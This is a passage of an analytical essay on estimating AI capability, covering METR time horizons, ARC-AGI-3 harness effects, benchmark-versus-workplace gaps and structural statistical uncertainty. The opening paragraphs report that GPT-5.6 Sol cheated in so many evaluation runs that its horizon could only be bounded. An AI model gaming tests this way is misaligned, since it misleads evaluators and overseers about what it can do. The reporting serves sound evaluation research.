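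Nobody knows how the cheating runs would have gone without cheating, but we can bound the honest pass rate. If all of them would have failed, it is (1 − c)s, where c is the share of runs that cheated and s is the pass rate among the rest. If all of them would have passed, it is (1 − c)s + c. These cases correspond to the horizons of 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, so the horizon without cheating lies between those figures, sampling error aside. This range is more informative than an average, though its upper end is at least about 24 times its lower end.

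METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots. METR also believes that its prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often an AI system cheats. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Even 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its task suite.

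METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra's best scores on the same set of games were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

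The harnesses differ in what Astra can remember. In the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much Astra thinks before it acts:

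| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, so they differ in more than the harness. The gap between harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 80 points when both use low effort, because effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

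A larger set of games would make both scores more precise, but there is no reason to expect it to bring them closer together, because each score is for a different system, made up of Astra and a different harness. The average of the two scores, 81.3%, does not describe the performance of either system.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison because AI systems from all developers use the same minimal interface, so a higher score can't be due to a better memory tool. When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

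But using the same harness for every AI system can lower some systems' scores more than others'. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its AI systems to keep their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's official harness discarded that reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. An AI system that relied less on retained reasoning would presumably gain less from the change.

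OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way. The two harnesses are fair in different senses, since the Standard harness gives every AI system the same tools and the Provider Adapter gives each system the tools its developer designed for it. METR chooses a harness for each AI system, which is closer to the second sense, so even the horizons on METR's chart don't all come from the same harness.

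### Benchmark tasks and work inside companies

The largest gap is between time horizons on benchmarks and what AI systems achieve in companies' daily work. OpenAI published its first data on such work in September 2026. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks from OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

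In November, OpenAI reported how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the software that serves AI systems to users.

METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons. Suppose a typical task in each group has the length at the group's geometric midpoint, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones. The two success rates for a month are then enough to calculate the slope β and both horizons:

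| Month | β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

Two points always fit such a curve perfectly, so the calculation doesn't test the curve's shape. The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are far below two hours, and the calculation uses no data in that range.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam also puts the 80% horizon inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes. He first adjusts OpenAI's success rates upwards, so the exact match with the rough calculation is partly luck. His adjustments allow for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and for errors in the tools that agents use. He says the uncertainty about these adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

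Naam puts Google's 80% horizon at about nine minutes. He reports that Google DeepMind published a chart of success by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period. He describes only OpenAI's figure as adjusted, so the two companies' horizons may not be comparable.

Naam then compares these horizons with the ones that ECI scores imply on METR's scale. The ECI-based estimates are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He grants that METR's chart may be correct about its own benchmark, and argues that the gap is growing.

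More tasks of the same kind from METR and years of complete session records from OpenAI would not close this gap, because the horizons come from different tasks and different definitions of success, and probably from different assumptions about who does the work. The factors of 33 and 41 are therefore not errors in measuring a single quantity, and it is more useful to ask what produces them.

METR's figures depend partly on the people it times, who are skilled contractors but come to each task with little background. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. It says that its times probably overestimate how long experts need in their daily work, and that employees of AI companies would be faster than its contractors.

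Naam accepts that this could explain a factor of up to ten. If it explained the full factor of ten, the remaining gaps would be factors of about 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google. This assumes that the companies' time estimates refer to their own experienced staff, but OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human would take". METR's times for long tasks are also somewhat uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

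Another part of the explanation is how clear the tasks are. METR's tasks are self-contained, while researchers' requests often depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and the result has to be useful to somebody. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the grading covers the quality of the work as a whole. According to METR, horizons are also 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, so a factor of 33 or 41 between benchmark tasks and company work is not surprising.

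OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks its staff delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing serving code (25%), and monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. The rate can also fall if researchers come to trust agents and give them harder work. Benchmark designers select tasks too, and METR mostly makes ones that AI systems can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two.

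How fast the gap is growing depends partly on the success rate used. In the rough calculation above, the 80% horizon barely moves between March and October, which fits Naam's claim. But the 50% horizon grows by a factor of 2.6, or one doubling every five months. That is faster than the long-run trend in METR's original paper (one doubling every six to seven months) but slower than more recent benchmark estimates (one every three to four months). At 50%, the gap would therefore still be growing, but more slowly than at 80%. The two horizons grow at different rates because the curve became flatter, which a change in the mix of tasks could have caused. Naam's conclusion about the size of the gap is therefore better supported than his conclusion about its growth.

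METR has started to test less tidy work itself. On 20 November 2026, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update based on public AI systems. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI systems had to design new capability evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

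On the time-horizon tasks, the same update found rapid progress. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. These details are second-hand. METR chose both kinds of task, so differences in what companies' staff delegate can't explain the difference between the two results. The need for judgment probably explains at least some of the gap between benchmarks and company work, but how much is unclear because a finding that no design was useful does not give a time horizon.

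### One capability or several

One could object that this separates the questions too neatly. Most people who look up a capability figure want to know how capable the AI system is, and don't care about a particular harness or a rule for counting cheating. Each figure gives them some evidence about capability. Astra's scores in both harnesses were the best any AI system had achieved, so the figures at least agree on which system was ahead.

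This is a fair reason to combine figures once somebody has worked out how each is related to the common factor, as Epoch AI does for the benchmarks in the ECI. Epoch AI could, for example, treat ARC-AGI-3 in the two harnesses as two benchmarks, with the Standard harness as the harder one. Scores of 62.7% and 99.9% might then indicate the same capability, which is very different from averaging them to get 81.3%.

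If the ratio between METR's horizons and OpenAI's internal data were stable, the two could be linked in a similar way, by dividing METR's horizon by about 33 to predict success at OpenAI. But estimating the ratio well would require measuring several AI systems on both kinds of task, and if Naam is right that the gap is growing, the estimate would soon be out of date.

Knowing what a figure is for often makes the choice easier. A person comparing AI systems from different developers should prefer the Standard harness. Someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own memory tools should prefer the Provider Adapter. A research manager deciding whether to delegate some serving code should look at the 25% success rate for that work before any benchmark horizon. A customer who can't use results obtained by cheating should prefer 11.3 hours to the other figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR doesn't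 trust that figure either.

A figure further from the intended use can be the better guide if it is much more precise. Suppose a benchmark overstates the relevant horizon by one doubling on average, with a random error SD of one doubling. Its typical total error is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 doublings. A small trial on exactly the intended work has no systematic error, but if its random error has an SD of two doublings, the benchmark is the better guide. With four times as many independent tasks, the trial's random error would fall to one doubling, and the trial would be better.

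When tracking progress over time, using the same harness or rule throughout matters more than which one is used. Someone who compared Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness with Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter would see a gain of 92 points, whereas the gain within the Standard harness was 55 points.

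## Structural uncertainty: one data set, many defensible answers

METR's standard analysis gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The same runs give a little over 8 hours if we assume instead that success falls off with task length equally fast for every AI system. Both assumptions are reasonable, and new runs of the same kind would not show which to prefer.

Statisticians call this structural uncertainty. It is doubt about which statistical model or method is right, in addition to the sampling error within any one of them. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) splits a statistical model into its structure and its parameters. In METR's case, the structure includes the shape of the curve, and the parameters are h and β. Analysts routinely report uncertainty about the parameters. But they often choose the structure by looking at the data and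 then calculate as if they had known it all along, which tends to make their intervals too narrow.

*Uncertainty, Policy Analysis and Statistics* (Hodges, 1988) also distinguishes structural uncertainty from technical uncertainty, which concerns how analysts carry out their techniques. The difference matters because analysts should correct a mistake, but a defensible alternative remains a possible answer.

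### Variance within methods and between them

Suppose several methods estimate the same quantity. Method i gives an estimate μ_i with variance σ_i², and has a weight w_i, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weighted average of the estimates is μ. The total variance is then

Σ w_i σ_i² + Σ w_i (μ_i − μ)².

The left-hand sum is the average variance within the methods, and the right-hand sum is the variance between their estimates. Draper uses this formula, a case of the law of total variance, to find how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of structure.

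An analyst who uses only one method gives it a weight of 1, so μ is that method's own estimate and the variance between methods is zero, even if other methods would have given different answers. METR's bootstrap has this limitation because it refits the same curve every time.

How much this matters depends on the sampling error. Suppose two equally weighted methods give horizons of 8 and 16 hours, which are one doubling apart. The variance between them is 0.25. If each method has a standard deviation (SD) of half a doubling, the variance within each is also 0.25, so the total SD is 0.71 doublings instead of 0.5. If each method has an SD of two doublings, the total SD rises only from 2 to 2.06.

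Draper's best example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after rubber seals failed. The forecast temperature at launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had taken off below 53°F. Draper fitted six statistical models of how the chance of damage to a seal depends on temperature. Five give nearly the same estimates at 53°F and above, but at 31°F their average estimates range from 0.54 to 0.97. The sixth, which assumes that temperature has no effect, gives 0.05, but it fits the earlier flights so badly that it gets almost no weight.

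At 31°F, the variance in the estimated chance of damage is 0.034 within the statistical models and 0.014 between them. The total is more than twice the variance from the most obvious model alone, a logistic curve in temperature. Draper's 90% interval for the chance of damage runs from 0.33 to 1, and an earlier analysis using only that curve gave 0.5 to 1, so the launch was too dangerous either way.

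A time horizon near the end of METR's task suite has a similar problem. The suite has few tasks that long, so fitted curves that agree where tasks are plentiful can cross 50% success at quite different task lengths.

### How a flatter curve raises the newest horizons

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry tested METR's analysis choices. He began with the mistake METR had just corrected, a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often use such penalties to prevent extreme estimates, but this one pulled every slope towards zero without a good reason.

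Flattening the curve raises a strong AI system's horizon (the task length at which its success rate is 50%) and lowers a weak one's. In an invented example, the data establish that a strong system passes 80% of one-hour tasks and a weak one passes 20% of ten-minute tasks. The strong system's horizon is 10 hours with a slope β of 0.6 and 16 hours with β = 0.5. The weak system's horizon is about one minute with β = 0.6 and 37 seconds with β = 0.5. A system in the middle has many tasks on both sides of its horizon, so its horizon hardly moves.

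Failures on easy tasks have the same effect as the penalty. With a 12-hour horizon and β = 1, METR's logistic curve implies one failure in about 720 attempts at a one-minute task. AI systems fail more often than that, so the fit flattens the whole curve to give those failures a higher probability. Removing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks therefore steepens its curve, which lowers its 50% horizon and almost doubles its 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

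Barry tried several curves that are less sensitive to these failures:

| Curve | Difference from METR's standard curve |
|---|---|
| Shared slope | Every AI system has the same β |
| Reliability ceiling | The chance of success never exceeds 99.5% |
| Cauchy | Success rates approach 0% and 100% much more slowly |
| Weibull | A formula from survival analysis treats failure at a task like a death |
| Non-parametric | No fixed formula; the curve follows success rates on tasks of similar length |

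The Cauchy curve, with the same 12-hour horizon and β = 1, implies one failure in about 21 attempts at a one-minute task. The reliability ceiling comes from research on people, who fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. Barry also fitted some curves by least squares, which limits the penalty for any one surprising result.

For Opus 4.6, reasonable curves give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of 2. The estimates for most other AI systems vary less. Across recent systems, the alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

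Different curves can still agree on which AI system is better. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's curve with exponential decay, in which success falls by the same proportion with every extra minute of human time. On a collection of mathematical programming problems, the two curves rank AI systems almost identically and give horizons of similar magnitude. But the simplest exponential curve fixes the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon. Under that curve, an AI system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, whereas METR's 80% figure for Opus 4.6 is 1 hour 10 minutes.

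Barry used cross-validation to see which curve predicts best. For each AI system, he left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the omitted results. The shared slope did best on both of his error measures. The Weibull curve, most of the logistic curves and one non-parametric curve performed about equally well.

This result slightly favours the shared slope, and therefore the lower figure for Opus 4.6. Pulling the slopes towards their average improves predictions, whereas METR's old penalty pulled them towards zero. But cross-validation can only score predictions about existing tasks, so it is a weak test of how a curve behaves near 12 hours, where METR has few tasks, and no test beyond 30 hours.

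### Five public tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so developers could have trained AI systems on them. Barry therefore refitted the horizons using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, the share of successful runs rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100% between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench.

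The RE-Bench tasks reward optimisation, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation in general. Excluding the public tasks therefore removes most of the evidence of a real strength and changes the mix of tasks used to estimate the horizon, so the fall from 12 hours to 7 doesn't only reflect the removal of cheating. Barry suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

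### Correcting for noisy human times

METR's task lengths contain errors too. Barry found that 80% of the lengths METR had to estimate are within a factor of about four of the true length.

Even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common, the time estimates for the longest tasks will mostly be too high, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. To reduce this bias, Barry counted every task longer than 8 hours as exactly 8 hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so gross overestimates of a few long tasks can't be the main reason they are that long.

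Random errors also flatten the curve. Tasks recorded as 8 hours long include some that really take 3 hours and others that take 20, which blurs the difference between long and short tasks. As before, a flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong AI system and lowers its 80% horizon.

Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but one can add more and see what happens. This is the idea behind SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Barry applied it in four steps:

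1. He estimated how large the errors already are. On a natural logarithmic scale, he put their SD at 0.78 for a single timed attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging several attempts makes the error smaller.
2. He added random errors with λ times the existing variance. For each value of λ, he made 200 noisier data sets.
3. He refitted the curve to every data set and measured how the horizon changed as λ increased.
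4. He extended that relationship backwards to λ = −1, where the added variance would exactly cancel the existing variance.

The relationship he used was

horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(bλ).

For Opus 4.6 and METR's standard curve, the correction lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, so e^(−b) is 0.64. Equivalently, doubling the variance of the errors would typically raise the horizon by 56%, but with that much added noise, the 95% range of individual results ran from no change to a 150% increase.

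The table shows the corrected 50% horizons for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected values follow from the percentage changes that Barry reports.

| Curve | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard logistic | 11.9 hours | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
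| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The correction reduced the ratio of the highest figure to the lowest from 1.4 to 1.15. Much of the disagreement between these curves apparently came from their different sensitivity to errors in the human times. A non-parametric curve gave no corrected 50% horizon, because with added noise it sometimes never fell to 50%.

The close agreement in the corrected columns shouldn't inspire too much confidence, because all the corrections rely on the same estimates of the errors and the same backward extrapolation. Barry can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. If the public tasks are also left out, the horizons are barely above 5 hours, the lower end of the interval Lee reports for METR's estimate.

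### Why the alternatives are not random scatter

Most of Barry's alternatives lower the newest 50% horizons. If they were scattered at random around METR's figure, about half would raise them.

The corrections point in the same direction because they mostly address the same problem, a curve that is too flat. In the standard analysis, failures on very short tasks flatten an AI system's curve, and treating noisy human times as exact flattens it further. Correcting either effect lowers the 50% horizon for an AI system near the top of the suite. The reductions overlap, so one can't multiply them together. Correcting for noise lowers the horizon estimate by 36% with the standard curve but by only 6% with the shared slope, where the estimate was already much lower.

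The variance formula can be applied to the eight corrected and uncorrected horizons that use all the tasks. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings. If it is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, its SD is 0.95 doublings and its variance is 0.90. If the eight estimates have equal weights and each has that much sampling error, the variance between them adds 0.09, for a total of 0.99, and the interval becomes only 5% wider.

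Including the alternatives shifts the central estimate much more than it widens the error bars. The geometric mean of the eight estimates is 8.8 hours, 27% below METR's 12 hours. Widening the error bars by 5% but keeping them centred on 12 hours would therefore omit most of the effect of the alternatives. Equal weights are arbitrary, and the next section considers better ones, but any positive weights would put the average below METR's figure because all seven alternatives are below it.

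These figures also support Barry's view that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. He estimates that the uncertainty from task choice is often a factor of 2 in both directions. He also warns that human time is a very imperfect measure of a task's difficulty for an AI system, a problem that changing the curve can't fix.

A shift in the estimates for only the newest AI systems can look like a change in the pace of progress. METR's horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, released six months apart, are 214 minutes and 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of 3.4 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 8.8 hours and GPT-5's stayed the same, the doubling time would be 4.6 months. Some of the alternatives would also move GPT-5's horizon a little, so the difference in doubling time is probably smaller.

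### A disagreement about older AI systems

Nguyen and Fithian found almost the opposite pattern. Their statistical models and the usual ones give the most different results for AI systems of the GPT-4 era, and nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

Nguyen and Fithian began with the shared slope, which had outperformed METR's standard curve in all but one of their tests. It assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, and they relaxed this assumption in two ways. One version converts human time into difficulty using a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which all 26 AI systems share. The spline can rise at different rates in different places, but it can't fall. Barry had tried a separate spline for each system without success, probably because each one had too little data.

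The other version is an item-response model, which estimates ability and each task's difficulty together, as the ECI does. Human time predicts a task's difficulty only roughly, and tasks in the same family tend to be harder or easier together. The model also gives repeated runs less weight than it would if they were independent. An AI system gets the same result on every run for 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected from independent runs.

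Both versions show that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both appear as equal tenfold steps on METR's chart. Some revised horizons for older AI systems fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

To test the new estimates, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They used four scores. The log score and the Brier score assess the predicted chances of success, and the other two assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly. An AI system's 50% horizon receives a penalty each time the system fails a task shorter than that horizon or passes a longer one. For the 80% horizon, the penalty for failing a shorter task is four times the penalty for passing a longer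 one.

They weighted each score in three ways (by task, by family and by METR's compromise between the two), giving twelve tests. Both new versions beat the shared slope on all twelve. Much of the gain comes from six AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The evidence is too weak to show a gain for most individual systems, so the case for the new versions depends on the pooled results.

The item-response version also shows that the 80% horizon is ambiguous. Suppose an AI system succeeds 98% of the time on the easier half of one-hour tasks and 50% of the time on the harder half. Its average success rate is 74%, so its 80% horizon is shorter than an hour. But on a task halfway between these difficulties on the logistic scale, it would succeed about 87% of the time, so an 80% horizon based on that typical task would be longer than an hour. Nguyen and Fithian use the average over tasks,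 which is what someone needs to know before giving the system a randomly chosen one-hour task.

The close fits for the strongest AI systems are weak support for METR's 12 hours, because all three statistical models in the comparison share assumptions that could make them agree even if the assumptions are false. They use a shared slope, which by itself lowers Opus 4.6 to about 8.4 hours in Barry's analysis, and they treat the human times as exact.

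The overall trend holds after the revision. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and revising the estimates for AI systems in the middle of a long series has little effect on the trend's slope. They also found that, after rescaling, METR's horizons matched the unconverted abilities from their item-response version almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The evidence for steady improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of minutes.

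The same problem could recur with longer tasks, at the top of the chart. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again between, say, 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement could more than triple an AI system's horizon.

### The shape of the trend

A further choice concerns the line through the horizons. METR's chart shows steady exponential growth, but other shapes can fit the same points.

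The table shows how much two fits to the same data can differ. One is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the other is a curve that can bend. Both use six of METR's horizons (GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) and extend to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Trend | Typical distance from the six horizons | Doubling time in September 2026 | Implied 50% horizon in September 2026 |
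|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 0.37 doublings | 4.8 months | 22 hours |
| Accelerating | 0.22 doublings | 2.7 months | 52 hours |

The accelerating curve fits the points more closely, but it has an extra parameter, so it would fit at least as well even if growth were steady. Both trends miss the points by less than the sampling error in Opus 4.6's horizon alone. The six horizons therefore aren't enough to tell which trend is right, yet the two estimates for September differ by a factor of 2.4. Faisal reported second-hand that Astra can finish tasks about a working week long, which would put its horizon near 40 hours, between the two estimates.

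Growth could also be slowing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 AI systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Such a curve looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its inflection point and then levels off. METR had reported that the inflection point of such a curve would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

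Ge and colleagues' S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they chose the S-curve to minimise this error, while METR minimised errors on a logarithmic scale. Squared errors in ordinary units of time depend almost entirely on the few longest horizons, so an exponential that fits well from seconds to hours can still score badly. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curve only on the data they used to fit it.

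Later AI systems provide a test of the S-curve. The ceiling of this kind of curve is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's older suite, so the ceiling should be below about 4.6 hours. Even scaled up to match GPT-5's 214 minutes on the newer suite, the ceiling is only about 7 hours. The lower end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours, which is above both ceilings.

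Ge and colleagues also offer a version that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for training it to reason step by step before answering. The basic part passes its inflection point in November 2024, just as reasoning begins to contribute, and the reasoning part passes its own in June 2026. This version stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so it would be almost impossible to distinguish it from the exponential using data from before that summer.

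METR's November 2026 update counts against a plateau that soon, since according to Newsroom America it found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Ge and colleagues also make a broader argument, that exponential growth can come from a series of S-curves, with each new technique taking over as the last one levels off, and that it will end if the breakthroughs stop. This is harder to test, because continued growth fits it as long as one can point to a new breakthrough. They present their forecast as a plausible competitor to METR's, and say that judging whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely depends more on knowledge of the field than on a better curve fit.

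### Alternatives that nobody tried

The variance between methods covers only the methods on the list. In a doctoral thesis on health economics, Strong defines structural uncertainty more broadly, as uncertainty about the prediction error that comes from using an incorrect statistical model. That error can exist even when every method on the list gives the same answer.

The Challenger example shows how much the list matters. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, repeated Draper's analysis on the same 23 flights, but with 24 statistical models instead of six, combining three curve shapes with eight sets of explanatory variables. The total variance rose from 0.047 to 0.116, and the share from differences between the statistical models rose from 29% to 87%. They also used different approximations, so the longer list may not account for the whole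 increase.

An analysis can't include every possible model. Draper notes that even for ten yes-or-no observations, a complete description of the possible statistical models needs more than 1,000 numbers. Ten observations are too few to choose among so many models, so someone has to decide which ones are worth considering. Draper suggests starting with a good model and extending it in the directions that the data and knowledge of the subject suggest.

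Even a long list of models can produce a range that falls far from the actual outcome. In 1980, a working group at Stanford forecast oil prices with ten econometric models under twelve scenarios. Under the main scenario, the average forecast for 1986 was $39 a barrel, with a 90% range from $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper later included all twelve scenarios and the error of each forecast. The resulting distribution was much wider but still gave only a 1% chance of a price below $14.

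METR's list omits the treatment of people who tried a task and failed, which could matter just as much. Barry did not account for them because that would have required a different kind of statistical model. The pseudonymous reanalysis discussed earlier did, and its horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The same increase would raise the 8.8-hour average for Opus 4.6 to between 11 and 13 hours, close to the original estimate from METR's standard analysis.

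## Combining estimates with weights

The eight horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 differ by much less than the sampling error in any one of them, so the choice of weights matters fairly little. It matters far more when methods disagree by more than their error bars.

Suppose method A gives the newest AI system a 50% time horizon of 8 hours and method B gives it 32 hours. Each estimate has an SD of half a doubling, with errors that are normal on a logarithmic scale. The 95% intervals are then 4.1 to 15.8 hours for A and 16.2 to 63 hours for B.

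If A and B estimated the same horizon with independent errors, each with the stated SD of 0.5 doublings, the difference between them would have an SD of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 doublings. The actual difference is two doublings, and one at least that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 cases. So either A and B estimate different quantities, in which case a report should not average them, or at least one has an error that its SD doesn't include.

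### Two ways to merge the estimates

Suppose the analysts have checked that A and B do estimate the same quantity. The linear opinion pool, which Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, list among the common ways to combine distributions, is a weighted average of the probability curves. With equal weights,

p(x) = ½ p_A(x) + ½ p_B(x),

where x is the horizon on a logarithmic scale. At 8 hours, A's curve is at its peak and B's is almost zero, so the pool's density is half of A's peak. At 16 hours, which is two SDs from both estimates, each curve has fallen to e^−2, or 13.5%, of its own peak. The pool therefore has two peaks with a dip between them, and the density at the bottom of the dip is 27% of the density at the peaks.

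A logarithmic pool multiplies the curves instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

p(x) ∝ p_A(x)^½ p_B(x)^½.

When both curves are normal with the same SD, the combined curve is also normal, with that SD, and is centred halfway between them. Here the combined estimate is 16 hours, give or take half a doubling.

| | Mean | Median | 95% interval | Chance of 11.3 to 22.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
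| A alone | 8.5 hours | 8 hours | 4.1 to 15.8 hours | 16% |
| B alone | 34 hours | 32 hours | 16.2 to 63 hours | 16% |
| Linear pool | 21 hours | 16 hours | 4.5 to 57 hours | 16% |
| Logarithmic pool | 17 hours | 16 hours | 8.1 to 31.6 hours | 68% |

Under the logarithmic pool, the probability that the horizon is within half a doubling of 16 hours is 68%, compared with only 16% under either A or B alone. The pool's 95% interval narrowly excludes both original estimates.

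The linear pool shows the disagreement better, but its median is a poor summary. The median lies in the dip, where there is little probability, so a small change in the weights changes it a lot. Raising A's weight from 50% to 60% lowers the median from 16 hours to 11, while the 95% interval hardly changes.

Which pool makes sense depends on why the two methods disagree. If one method is right and nobody knows which, the horizon is probably near 8 hours or near 32, as in the linear pool. If both methods have hidden errors, the horizon could easily be in between. Suppose these errors are independent and just large enough to make a gap of two doublings typical. Each method then has a total SD of 1.4 doublings, and their average has an SD of one doubling. The combined estimate is 16 hours, with an interval from 4.1 to 62. This interval is close to the linear pool's, but 16 hours is now the most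 likely value. Neither case justifies the logarithmic pool's narrow interval.

Two equally weighted normal curves with the same SD produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two SDs apart. Two SDs here equal a factor of two, so for estimates of 8 and 15 hours the linear pool would have one broad peak, and the choice between the pools would matter much less.

### Bayesian model averaging

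Equal weights ignore how well each method has done. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a linear pool whose weights come from the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, present it as a cure for the overconfidence that comes from choosing one statistical model and forgetting the alternatives. The formula is

p(Δ|D) = Σ p(Δ|M_k, D) p(M_k|D).

Δ is the quantity of interest, here the horizon, D is the data, and M_k is one of the candidate statistical models. The weight of each candidate is its probability given the data:

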